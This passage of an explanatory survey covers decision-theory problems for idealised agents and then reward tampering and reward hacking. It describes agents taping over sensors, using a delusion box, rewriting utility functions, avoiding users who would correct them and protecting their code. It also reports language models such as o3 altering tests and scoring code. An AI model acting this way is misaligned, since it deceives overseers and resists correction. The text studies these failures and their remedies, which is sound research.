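Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable environment. The weight AIXI initially gives each environment depends on the programming language used to measure how simple that environment is. The choice of language hardly matters for predicting a sequence, because it changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant, but it can matter a great deal for choosing actions.

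Leike and Hutter start with any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, such as "always clean the ground floor". They add a hypothesis to AIXI's usual ones. It makes the same predictions as the others as long as the agent obeys the rule, but predicts zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. They call weights that strongly favour this hypothesis a *dogmatic prior*.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent gives the punishing hypothesis, which predicts zero reward upstairs, ten times the weight of all the usual hypotheses combined. Staying on the ground floor is worth 0.2. Going upstairs is worth 0.9 under the usual hypotheses, but they hold only one eleventh of the weight, so the agent values it at 0.9/11, or about 0.08, and stays downstairs. All the hypotheses predict the same events on the ground floor, so nothing the agent sees there changes their weights, and the ratio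 is still ten to one after a million days. The agent goes upstairs only if the value of staying falls below about 0.08, when it has little to lose.

Such an agent can predict very well and still choose badly. AIXI's forecasts of the results of its own policy converge on the truth, and only its forecasts about actions it doesn't take can stay wrong. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI could follow a rule that gets a third of the bits right, even though random guessing would get half.

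The theorem shows that bad priors exist, but not that a designer is likely to pick one. Still, a prior of this strength is only four bits away from an ordinary one by one measure, the number of extra bits needed to run the ordinary language's programs in the distorted language. Leike and Hutter suggest rejecting such languages as unnatural, but they report that an attempt to define a natural one failed. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to a wider range of Bayesian agents. However, threats about the distant future don't deter an agent that cares only about its next reward. An agent that looks ever further ahead also does well if it considers only fully observable environments in which no mistake is permanent.

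The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it always chose the action with the highest expected utility. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the hypotheses' weights, and acts for a while as if it were true. The robot would draw one of its usual hypotheses about one time in eleven and might then go upstairs, where a single unit of reward would refute the punishing hypothesis.

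But a robot that expects to be harmed on the stairs can't find out whether it is right without going there. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, an agent guaranteed to eventually perform well on average, has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet that guarantee by falling into a trap with no way out and no reward, because every action there is equally good. Exploration is therefore a good remedy only in a simulator or where people can undo the damage.

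### Forecasts that change what they predict

A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce forecasts that influence their own outcomes. If the applicant defaults, the bank's records may confirm a forecast that helped cause the default.

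Their model of a biased coin also applies to the bank. Suppose 70% of a group of applicants would default if the bank forecast a risk of 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the true rate by 0.2 points. If the bank forecasts 70%, then 74% default. When it retrains on the new data, it forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. The figures settle at 75%, where forecast and outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecaster *performatively stable*, meaning no other forecaster would do better on the data that this one produces. Retraining will never change it, although a lower forecast would have led to fewer defaults.

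Making accuracy the goal doesn't help. If the bank takes into account how its forecasts affect defaults and minimises its average squared error, it will forecast 83.3%. That raises the default rate to 76.7%, and the error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833. The forecast is too high, but it causes more borrowers to default, and outcomes are easier to predict when more of them are the same.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a stable point if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. In the bank's case, each round reduces the distance to that point to a fifth of what it was. Without such conditions, retraining may never converge. For example, the robot might publish a forecast of whether a corridor will be busy. If people avoid the corridor when the forecast is "busy" and use it when the forecast is "quiet", every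 forecast is wrong, and each round of retraining replaces it with the other.

Social scientists have long worried that people's responses to a forecast can make it wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes accurate economic forecasting impossible in general. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can always avoid systematic error by choosing at random among several forecasts, and gave an efficient way to find the right mixture from data. The result requires no assumption about how smoothly people respond.

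The result is less useful than it sounds. In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster that alternates at random between 50% and very slightly more is right on average, but its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A constant forecast of 0% has a squared error of only 0.01, because the event then happens 1% of the time.

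A better remedy is to treat publishing a forecast as an action. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) expresses the forecaster's expected error with the same "do" operator. It also compares deploying the forecaster with not deploying it, a comparison that Perdomo and colleagues leave out. The bank would have to vary its forecasts and measure the effect on defaults, then judge the forecasts by how borrowers fare as well as by accuracy. An agent scored only on accuracy has a reason to make the world more predictable, much as an agent that controls its own inputs has a reason to alter them.

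### Reasoning about one's own choice

An agent that is part of the world it models can, in principle, predict its own action. This makes it hard to say what would happen if the agent acted differently. If the agent is certain that it won't take an action, the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given that action divides zero by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate a worse difficulty with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the amount of money it gets. It knows its own program and the rules of its world, which gives it whichever bill it takes. The program searches for a long time for a proof of some sentence of the form "if the agent takes the 5 it gets *x*, and if it takes the 10 it gets *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

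Given enough time to search, the agent takes the 5, even though the 10 is worth more. The argument for this uses the following sentence, *S*: "If the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0."

1. Suppose that *S* has a proof. The agent finds it and, because 5 is greater than 0, takes the 5.
2. The world then pays 5, so the first half of *S* is true.
3. The agent has not taken the 10. In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the second half of *S* is true as well.
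4. So if *S* has a proof, *S* is true. The agent can prove this much by examining its own program.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that if a system can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*.
6. So *S* does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

The agent has made no logical error, and experience will never contradict its forecasts. It expected 5 from taking the 5 and got 5. The claim about the 10 is true only because the agent never takes the 10.

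Some obvious repairs fail. The agent could look for the shortest proofs first and act on whatever it finds. It would then take the 10 in this simple world, but if the world's program is harder to analyse, the misleading proof can be the shorter one. Making the agent uncertain about its own action lets it calculate the expected utility of each option, but the results can still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would come to harm in other ways too, so the agent expects turning right to go badly and always turns left.

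Forcing the agent to take each action occasionally, at times it can't predict, works better. An agent that sometimes takes the 10 at random will learn what the 10 is worth. But random actions can have different consequences from habitual ones. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an employer who can read an applicant's program is hiring a security guard. The employer might tolerate a program that occasionally steals by accident, but would never hire one that steals as a policy. If the agent learned about theft only from its random thefts, and those were profitable, it would wrongly conclude that a policy of stealing would be profitable too.

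Ordinary planners avoid the five-and-ten problem because they treat their own action as a free input instead of predicting it. This is the best remedy for a cleaning robot, but it gives wrong answers where other parts of the world depend on a prediction of the agent, as the employer's decision does. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show that, although people take the $10 without difficulty, nobody has a general account of what "if I did otherwise" means for an agent that can reason about itself. They don't expect real machines to get stuck over a $5 bill.

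### Tiny probabilities of huge utilities

When an agent maximises expected utility, a large enough value can make up for almost any improbability. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of one in 10¹² to the idea that flicking a certain light switch will remove 10¹⁵ units of dust. The expected utility of flicking it is 1,000, far more than the 9.4 from the fast cleaning plan. Trying the switch would refute the idea, but the robot could spend all its remaining operating time testing equally unlikely ones, about other switches or about flicking this one twice.

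*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the problem with a stranger who demands five dollars and claims that he will otherwise use magic powers to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. AIXI's starting weights favour hypotheses with short descriptions, but a very short description can specify a very large number. Writing 10¹⁰⁰ instead of 10¹⁵ takes one more digit. If that digit makes the hypothesis ten times less probable, the number of people threatened is still 10⁸⁵ times larger.

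The stranger might also kill the people because he was paid. Yudkowsky argues that this possibility would have to cancel exactly with the possibility that he kills them because he wasn't paid, since with stakes this large, the slightest difference between the two probabilities outweighs everything else.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises a magical reward in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver any promised reward at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, for an expected gain of 100 days against a loss of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. The offer involves no infinite values, so the standard objections to Pascal's original wager about God don't apply. Pascal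 loses because he names his probability before he hears the size of the reward. Earlier in the dialogue, he turns down an offer of 20,000 livres because he thinks so large a repayment is less likely than a small one.

An agent can't always protect itself by lowering the probability as the stakes rise. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proved this for agents resembling AIXI whose utility functions are computable and have no upper or lower limit. As a simple illustration, if the first hypothesis has probability 1/2 and utility 2, the second has probability 1/4 and utility 4, and so on, each adds exactly 1 to the expected utility, so the total grows without limit.

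An agent could avoid that series with probabilities that shrink faster, but de Blanc's proof shows that no computable rule for shrinking them is fast enough. The proof uses a function *B*(*n*), the largest number produced by any of the first *n* programs in an ordered list of all computer programs. *B* outgrows every computable function infinitely often, because some short programs run for an extremely long time and then print an extremely large number. The agent's hypotheses include worlds whose utility is at least as large as these outputs. The probabilities of these worlds fall no faster than some computable function allows, so infinitely many of them contribute a term with an absolute value of 1 or more to the sum. The sum therefore has no finite value for any action, and the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de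 Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and judge their whole future by what they perceive.

The simplest solution is a *bounded* utility function, one that can't exceed some limit. De Blanc showed that for computable utility functions, the sums converge exactly when the function is bounded. Standard AIXI already meets this condition, because its rewards lie in a fixed range and later ones count for less. The limit must also be low enough that the robot doesn't prefer the light switch. At odds of one in 10¹², it must be below 9.4 × 10¹², so a limit of 10¹⁵ would be too high.

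Bounding the robot's utility does no harm, because an office contains only so much dust. But if an agent is responsible for many lives and its utility levels off at around a million lives saved, it will be almost indifferent between saving a million people and saving a billion. Unbounded utility also has a strange consequence, which *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* attributes to the economist Robert Aumann. For any probability, however small, there would have to be some prize so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it.

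Ignoring probabilities below some threshold also stops the mugger, but then the agent's choices depend on how finely it divides up the possibilities. With a threshold of one in 10¹⁰, it would consider a one in 10⁹ risk of fire. If it listed a hundred equally likely ways for that fire to start, each would fall below the threshold, and it would ignore the whole risk. Risks that are negligible one at a time also add up. If ten million robots each took 10,000 actions a day, and each ignored a one in 10¹¹ chance of starting a fire with each action, together they would start about one fire a day.

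De Blanc also suggests considering fewer hypotheses, but an agent can't learn that it lives in a world it has ruled out. Yudkowsky considers a milder version, in which hypotheses get less weight if they require a lot of computation. He objects that such an agent might believe the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, since simulating a backdrop takes far less computation. For an agent with a limited job, a bounded utility function is the best of these options, because the designers can see in advance what they give up by using it.

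## Agents that tamper with their own score

A limit on utility stops the robot from pursuing extremely large rewards, but the robot may be able to reach the limit without cleaning anything. Suppose a room holds 12 units of dust, a sensor facing the floor measures how much is left, and the robot's score is the drop in the reading. If the robot sticks tape over the sensor, the reading falls from 12 to 0 and the robot scores 12, compared with 9.4 for the fast cleaning plan. The world model correctly predicts that the floor will stay dirty, but the planner still chooses the tape because the score depends only on the reading.

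*Reward tampering* is the kind of reward hacking in which an agent changes the process that computes its score, or the data fed into that process. Its older name, *wireheading*, comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats could stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains through an electrode. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) reports that the rats quickly became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep.

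### The program, its data and its feedback

An agent can tamper with the program that computes its score, with the data that program receives, or with the feedback that trains it.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text. A bug lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, so it no longer needs to win. Real software has similar bugs. Some versions of a Super Mario game let a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves.

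Taping over the dust sensor is tampering with the data. A hypothetical self-driving car would do the same if it found a bug in its GPS receiver, used it to appear to be at its destination, and stopped driving.

When people correct an agent's score over time, the agent can avoid them or influence the feedback they give. Everitt and Hutter's group mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter their users' moods to get more likes. They class this with tampering with the scoring program, since both change the rule that scores the agent. A remedy that protects this rule can still leave the agent able to tamper with the sensor.

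### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled data tampering with a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. With each action, the agent can send the box a program, which the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked what four idealised agents, all based on AIXI, would do with it.

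An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show the maximum reward at every step. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes sets the box to show observations that count as success. This agent's utility halves with each step of delay, so if faking success takes two steps and achieving it takes five, the agent will fake it once it thinks the box has more than a 1/8 chance of working. An agent that seeks to predict its observations sets the box to show something trivially predictable.

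Only an agent that seeks knowledge, by ruling out as many possible worlds as it can, avoids using the box constantly. The box can show such an agent only what the agent itself wrote. This is little help to designers who want a robot to clean floors.

An agent may not be certain that such a box exists. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box, and *r* the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 if the box exists and at worst nothing if it doesn't, so it expects at least *p*. If it doesn't try, it gets *r* if there is a box and at best 1 if there isn't, so it expects at most *pr* + (1 − *p*). The agent will therefore use the box once

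$$p > pr + (1 - p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With *r* = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. With *r* = 0.9, it rises to 0.91, because an agent that already does well has less to gain. The derivation assumes the best case for honest behaviour, so a real agent might start using the box at a lower *p*. If the robot would earn 0.6 whether or not there was a box, it would use the box once *p* passed 0.6. A few successful trials would probably take *p* past either figure.

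A robot that has taped over its sensor to get the maximum reward has nothing more to gain, but it may still act to protect that reward. Ring and Orseau studied agents that can fake their reward in an environment that can also alter their code. In a simple version where any altered agent gets no reward, the best reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it already has the maximum reward and can lose it only by being changed. It can fake the reward without altering its other observations, so it can still detect threats to its code.

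The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker generally have to replace their whole view of the world, so they may first need a safe place to do it. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent could find safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. They present most of these results as arguments rather than proofs.

### Scoring the world instead of the signal

The main repair is to change what the agent scores. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of valuing an action:

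$$V_{\text{reward}}(a) = \sum_{s,r} P(s \mid a)\,P(r \mid s)\,r \qquad V_{\text{utility}}(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,u(s)$$

Here *s* is the state of the world that results from action *a*, *r* is the reward signal the agent receives there, and *u* is its utility function. The first agent values the signals it expects to receive, and the second values the states it expects to bring about. Two cleaning robots with the same world model would both predict that taping over the sensor leaves 12 units of dust on the floor and a reading of 0. The first robot scores this as 12, and the second scores it as 0 because no dust has been removed. The second robot chooses the fast cleaning plan, and it has a reason to keep its sensor uncovered because it needs the sensor to find dust.

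*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) develops this idea for agents that have to learn their world model. The agent first infers a model from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the model. If it can't see a room but is 90% sure the room is clean, it counts 0.9 of the utility of a clean room. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges their happiness from that belief. A film about contented dogs wouldn't change his estimate. He shows with two simple examples that such agents avoid the delusion box, but acknowledges that this is not a proof for any broad class of agents.

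Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) starts from the objection that maximising reward is not a human goal. His agent assigns a probability to each of many possible utility functions and updates these probabilities from experience. According to the essay *Value learners & wireheading*, the agent scores each possible future by the utility functions that would be probable if that future came about. This can leave a loophole, and Everitt and Hutter warn that some value-learning agents may alter their own input so that the evidence favours a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

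One proposed agent avoids tampering by restricting its actions. It learns the utility function from rewards, but it may take an action only if the reward forecast from its world model agrees with the forecast from its beliefs about what people value. Suppose a cleaning robot considers taping over its dirt sensor. Its world model predicts a full score almost with certainty, but few plausible utility functions give full marks to a dirty floor. The forecasts disagree, so the robot may not tape the sensor, and its designers don't have to list the possible ways of tampering in advance. It remains an open question how to build a real agent whose two forecasts reliably agree when it hasn't tampered.

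### Agents that can rewrite their utility function

An agent that scores the world might still be able to replace the function it scores with. In a 2016 paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues compare three such agents. Suppose a robot gets a utility of 0.6 for each step it cleans, utility per step can't exceed 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. While cleaning for one more step, the robot can switch to a utility function that gives everything a 1, after which it would stand still.

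| Agent | How it judges the switch | Value of switching | Value of not switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the function it will have afterwards | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that it will keep cleaning | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present function, foreseeing that it will stop cleaning | 0.6 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent switches utility functions, the realistic agent refuses, and the ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might switch by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, it only makes changes that leave its actual behaviour equally good by its original utility function. Designers therefore don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to such an agent. The proof assumes the agent can make any change at any time, so the result also covers agents with less access to their own code.

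The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the data it receives. A realistic chess agent whose utility function reads the result from a chess program could still alter that program to report wins. A realistic agent also protects a badly written utility function as firmly as a good one.

### Rocks and diamonds

In a 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues compared several agent designs in a small grid world. The designers want the agent to push diamonds, and no rocks, into a goal area. One switch sets the reward for each rock to +1 or −1, and a second does the same for diamonds. The agent can flip either switch by walking over it. Both start in the wrong position, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects both switches.

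| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| The rewards it will receive | Sets both switches to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward by the present settings, foreseeing that new settings would change its later behaviour | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Reward by the present settings, ignoring that effect | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds once corrected |
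| The intended reward, which it tries to learn from the user | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |
| Reward by the settings the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts those settings and collects diamonds |

Judging the future by the present settings is called *current-reward-function optimisation*. At step *k*, the agent maximises the first of these sums instead of the second:

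$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

where *S_t* is the state at time *t* and *Θ_t* the settings of the reward function at that time. Flipping a switch doesn't change *Θ_k*, so the agent gains nothing directly from doing it. It can still gain indirectly, because its future self will act on the new settings. An agent that takes this into account protects the settings it has, as the realistic agent does. One that ignores it has no reason to prevent a correction or to cause one.

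Ignoring the effect of changes is a fault in the earlier paper, because the agent may damage itself, but an advantage in the grid world, because the user can correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues say that whether an agent should ignore these effects depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it.

They derived these incentives from diagrams of what can influence what. An agent, however capable, can have a reason to influence something only if the diagram has a chain of causes from the agent's action, through that thing, to its reward. This holds only if the diagram is right. The analysis assumes that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the settings and cooperated only with agents whose settings were friendly, the agent would have a reason to change its settings.

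Agents that learn what the user intends still have an incentive to gather information, and might interrogate the user forcefully to get it. They will also ignore a correction if they mistakenly judge it to be uninformative.

In a second grid world, the agent can tamper with its data. It sees only four squares at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. If the reward counts the diamonds in view, the agent earns the most by covering the lens with pictures and going to the goal area. The designers can instead compute the reward from the agent's beliefs, as Hibbard proposed. The agent has to keep track of where the real diamonds are to predict accurately what it will see if it later removes the pictures.

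An agent has less incentive to cover the camera from which its reward is calculated if it also needs that camera to see. If the cleaning robot steers by a camera and uses the dust sensor only for its score, it can block the dust sensor and still navigate.

### Finding the dust in a learned model

With all these repairs, the designers must still specify which part of the world model the utility function should evaluate. "Dust on the floor" may be a named variable in a hand-written program, but in a neural network it is a pattern spread across many numbers, and Everitt and Hutter warn that this can make a good utility function very hard to specify. Hibbard proposes describing the intended things in words, pictures or sounds, and having the agent match these descriptions to structures in its model. He accepts that a description may match nothing, but it could also match the wrong thing. If the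 designers describe dust with pictures from the sensor, the closest structure in the model may be "what the sensor shows", and the agent could again use the tape to raise its score.

Current planners that learn from video could in principle tamper with their own scores. The robot-arm planner in *V-JEPA 2* tries to match its camera view to a picture of the goal, so holding a print of that picture in front of the lens could score as well as finishing the task.

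The model's internal code can also change as it learns. Everitt and colleagues give the example of two models that both assign 90% probability to the same fact, but one represents this as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function written for the first would reward the opposite behaviour in the second. An agent that judges its plans with its present model has no reason to exploit such changes, but the designers still have to update the utility function to match later versions of the model.

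An agent can also fail because its model is wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, writes that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. However, model errors and wireheading can look identical from the outside. A robot that wrongly believes tape removes dust will also tape over its sensor, even if it scores only the state of the floor.

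### Do trained agents seek reward?

The agents discussed so far have reward or utility written into the formula that picks their actions. In reinforcement learning, a network usually receives rewards and has to learn what they are given for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent learning this way can't distinguish the reward signal from what the signal is meant to report.

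In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera reads. These hypotheses predict different rewards only if something comes between the box and the camera.

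Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent considers holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box determines its reward, it still gets 0.6 and has lost nothing but a little effort. If the camera does, it gets 1. The test is worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera hypothesis unlikely, and the result will favour that hypothesis, because the camera really does determine the reward. The argument depends on several premises:

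1. The agent plans far ahead, using a world model that it has learned, to maximise the reward it predicts.
2. It thinks of both hypotheses and has no strong built-in bias towards the intended one.
3. Testing them costs little.
4. Its actions are varied enough to let it interfere with the signal.
5. If people try to stop it, it can outwit them.

From these premises, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent would take over its own reward and try to secure that control. According to the University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would also outcompete people for resources such as energy.

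Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens habits without necessarily becoming the goal. This bears mainly on the first premise. A robot that never taped over its sensor in training was never rewarded for it, so there was no such habit to strengthen. If the robot came to care about clean floors, it would reject the tape, as the realistic agent does, because tape leaves the floor dirty.

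The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Cohen's finding applies only to advanced algorithms that explicitly plan over the long term with a learned model, according to *Michael Cohen*, his profile at the research organisation LawZero. Such a planner has predicted reward in its formula, so the first premise is true by design and the argument is strong. Applying that premise to a trained policy means guessing what the network has learned.

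That guess is still compatible with Turner's mechanism. If a robot happens to tape over its sensor once during training, the high reward strengthens that behaviour. And a network trained on thousands of tasks might learn to work out what will score well, because this helps with all of them. Neither argument is enough to determine which of these happens, and the outcome may depend on the training method.

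### Two experiments with easy tampering

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) let language models set their own rewards. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. Training ran for 500 rounds under each of three conditions. In the first, an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

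The effect was largest on summaries. When Llama's grade of its own work set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of 0.20 under external scoring. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92. The gap was about 0.55 even when the grades didn't affect the reward, so the model was already overconfident, and control over the reward added roughly 0.37. On film reviews, the gap under self-set rewards was only about 0.20. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades.

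The inflated grades show that training can teach a model to tamper when tampering only requires writing a high number. The low accuracy is less surprising, because nothing in the third condition rewarded a good summary. The experiment does not show whether Cohen or Turner is right, because a model would write high grades whether it had learned to seek reward or training had only strengthened the habit of writing them.

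Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a setting in which tampering competes with a real task. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Besides the reward for finishing, it has three "needs" (to explore, to grasp things and to open doors), which grow over time and which it can relieve by doing those things. With *h* for the level of each need, the extra reward at each step is the fall in

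$$D = h_{\text{explore}}^2 + h_{\text{grasp}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2$$

Each need starts at 0.5, so *D* starts at 0.75. The rewards over an episode add up to the starting value of *D* minus its final value, so they cannot total more than 0.75. Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards like this as a safer target because they limit how much an agent can gain by exploiting them.

Metoyer then gave the agent an action that resets all three needs to zero. With this action available, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They solved a second task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

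The agents could have earned more reward by completing the task than by abandoning it. In the 200 sampled layouts of the first task, an agent that pressed the reset once or twice and then reached the goal could collect a discounted reward of at least 1.46, while the trained agents collected about 0.7. Depending on the settings, they pressed the reset on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for random choice among the seven actions. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and they often picked up the key but seldom opened the door. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure to learn the task rather than as learning to tamper. A likely reason is that the resets kept the needs low, so picking up the key and opening the door earned too little to guide the agents to the goal.

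These agents were poor reward maximisers, which fits Turner's warning against assuming that training produces agents that pursue reward. They still failed at the task because they could tamper. Under one set of training conditions, agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs with only the reward for finishing, but in just 1 of 20 when the tamperable reward was added.

With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, the agent again succeeded in 20 of 20 runs, but with a penalty of 0.01 it succeeded in only 3 of 20. Tampering was easy to penalise in this grid world because it was a single action the designer had put there. The designers of a cleaning robot would have to recognise the tape, and every other way of fooling the sensor, before they could penalise them.

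## Reward hacking by trained models

Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so a trained policy can learn to tape over its dust sensor without predicting what the tape will do. The search for a high score happens throughout training, and the finished policy follows the habits that result. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how training shapes models, calls the simplest version of this idea behavioural selection.

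Suppose the robot starts out taping the sensor in one room out of 1,000 and cleaning the others. Taping earns 12 points and cleaning earns 9.4 on average. In a simplified model of training, each round changes the probability *p* of taping by the rule

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1 - p}\; e^{\eta\,(12 - 9.4)}$$

where *η* sets the size of the training steps. With *η* = 0.5, the odds of taping grow 3.7-fold each round. After five rounds the robot tapes the sensor in 40% of rooms, and after six in 71%.

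Unlike a planner, the policy has to find the tape by chance during training, because a probability that starts at zero stays at zero. Real training is much noisier than this rule, and several pressures act on a model at once. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which of these pressures make a given trait more common.

The classic cases come from games and simulated robots. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course went round in circles hitting the same few targets and never finished the race. In another experiment, researchers wanted a simulated arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the boat's network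 had no information about what the objects in the game represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have recognised that it was cheating. Language models can usually recognise when they are cheating.

### Cheating by language-model agents

METR, an organisation that tests new AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 and other models automatically scored tasks in programming and AI research. In some runs the model altered the tests or the scoring code, or looked for stored answers, instead of solving the problem. An early version of o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of research problems. On one RE-Bench problem it cheated in every run. RE-Bench lets the model read the whole scoring function, which may explain the gap, but its tasks may also be harder, and the software around the model was different. People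 who attempted the same tasks earned money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes", so it may have treated those as puzzles in which any solution counts. METR also added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned a hack in 14 of the 20 runs, although it could probably tell that the scenario was artificial.

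These rates are probably too low. On a batch of runs by an older model, METR compared an automated monitor with a manual review of suspiciously high scores. Together they found five hacks, but the monitor missed one of them and the review missed two.

Programming tasks with visible tests make cheating unusually easy. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, therefore built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a customer-service model must give every customer a link to rate it, and the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. xAI's Grok 4 did so most, and two of Anthropic's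 Claude models did so least.

They also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed the settings more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase comes from greater skill, since some of the first models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

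### Habit or planning?

A model that writes out its reasoning can also search for a hack while it works, much as a planner would. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this by varying how long models could reason. Extra reasoning should increase hacking if models work out their hacks, but might reduce it if hacks are mostly habits that a model can reconsider. All six models hacked more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error, and every model hacked less in at least one setting. The two Claude models hacked at least as much when they wrote no reasoning as when they did. Hacking seems to come partly from habit and partly from reasoning.

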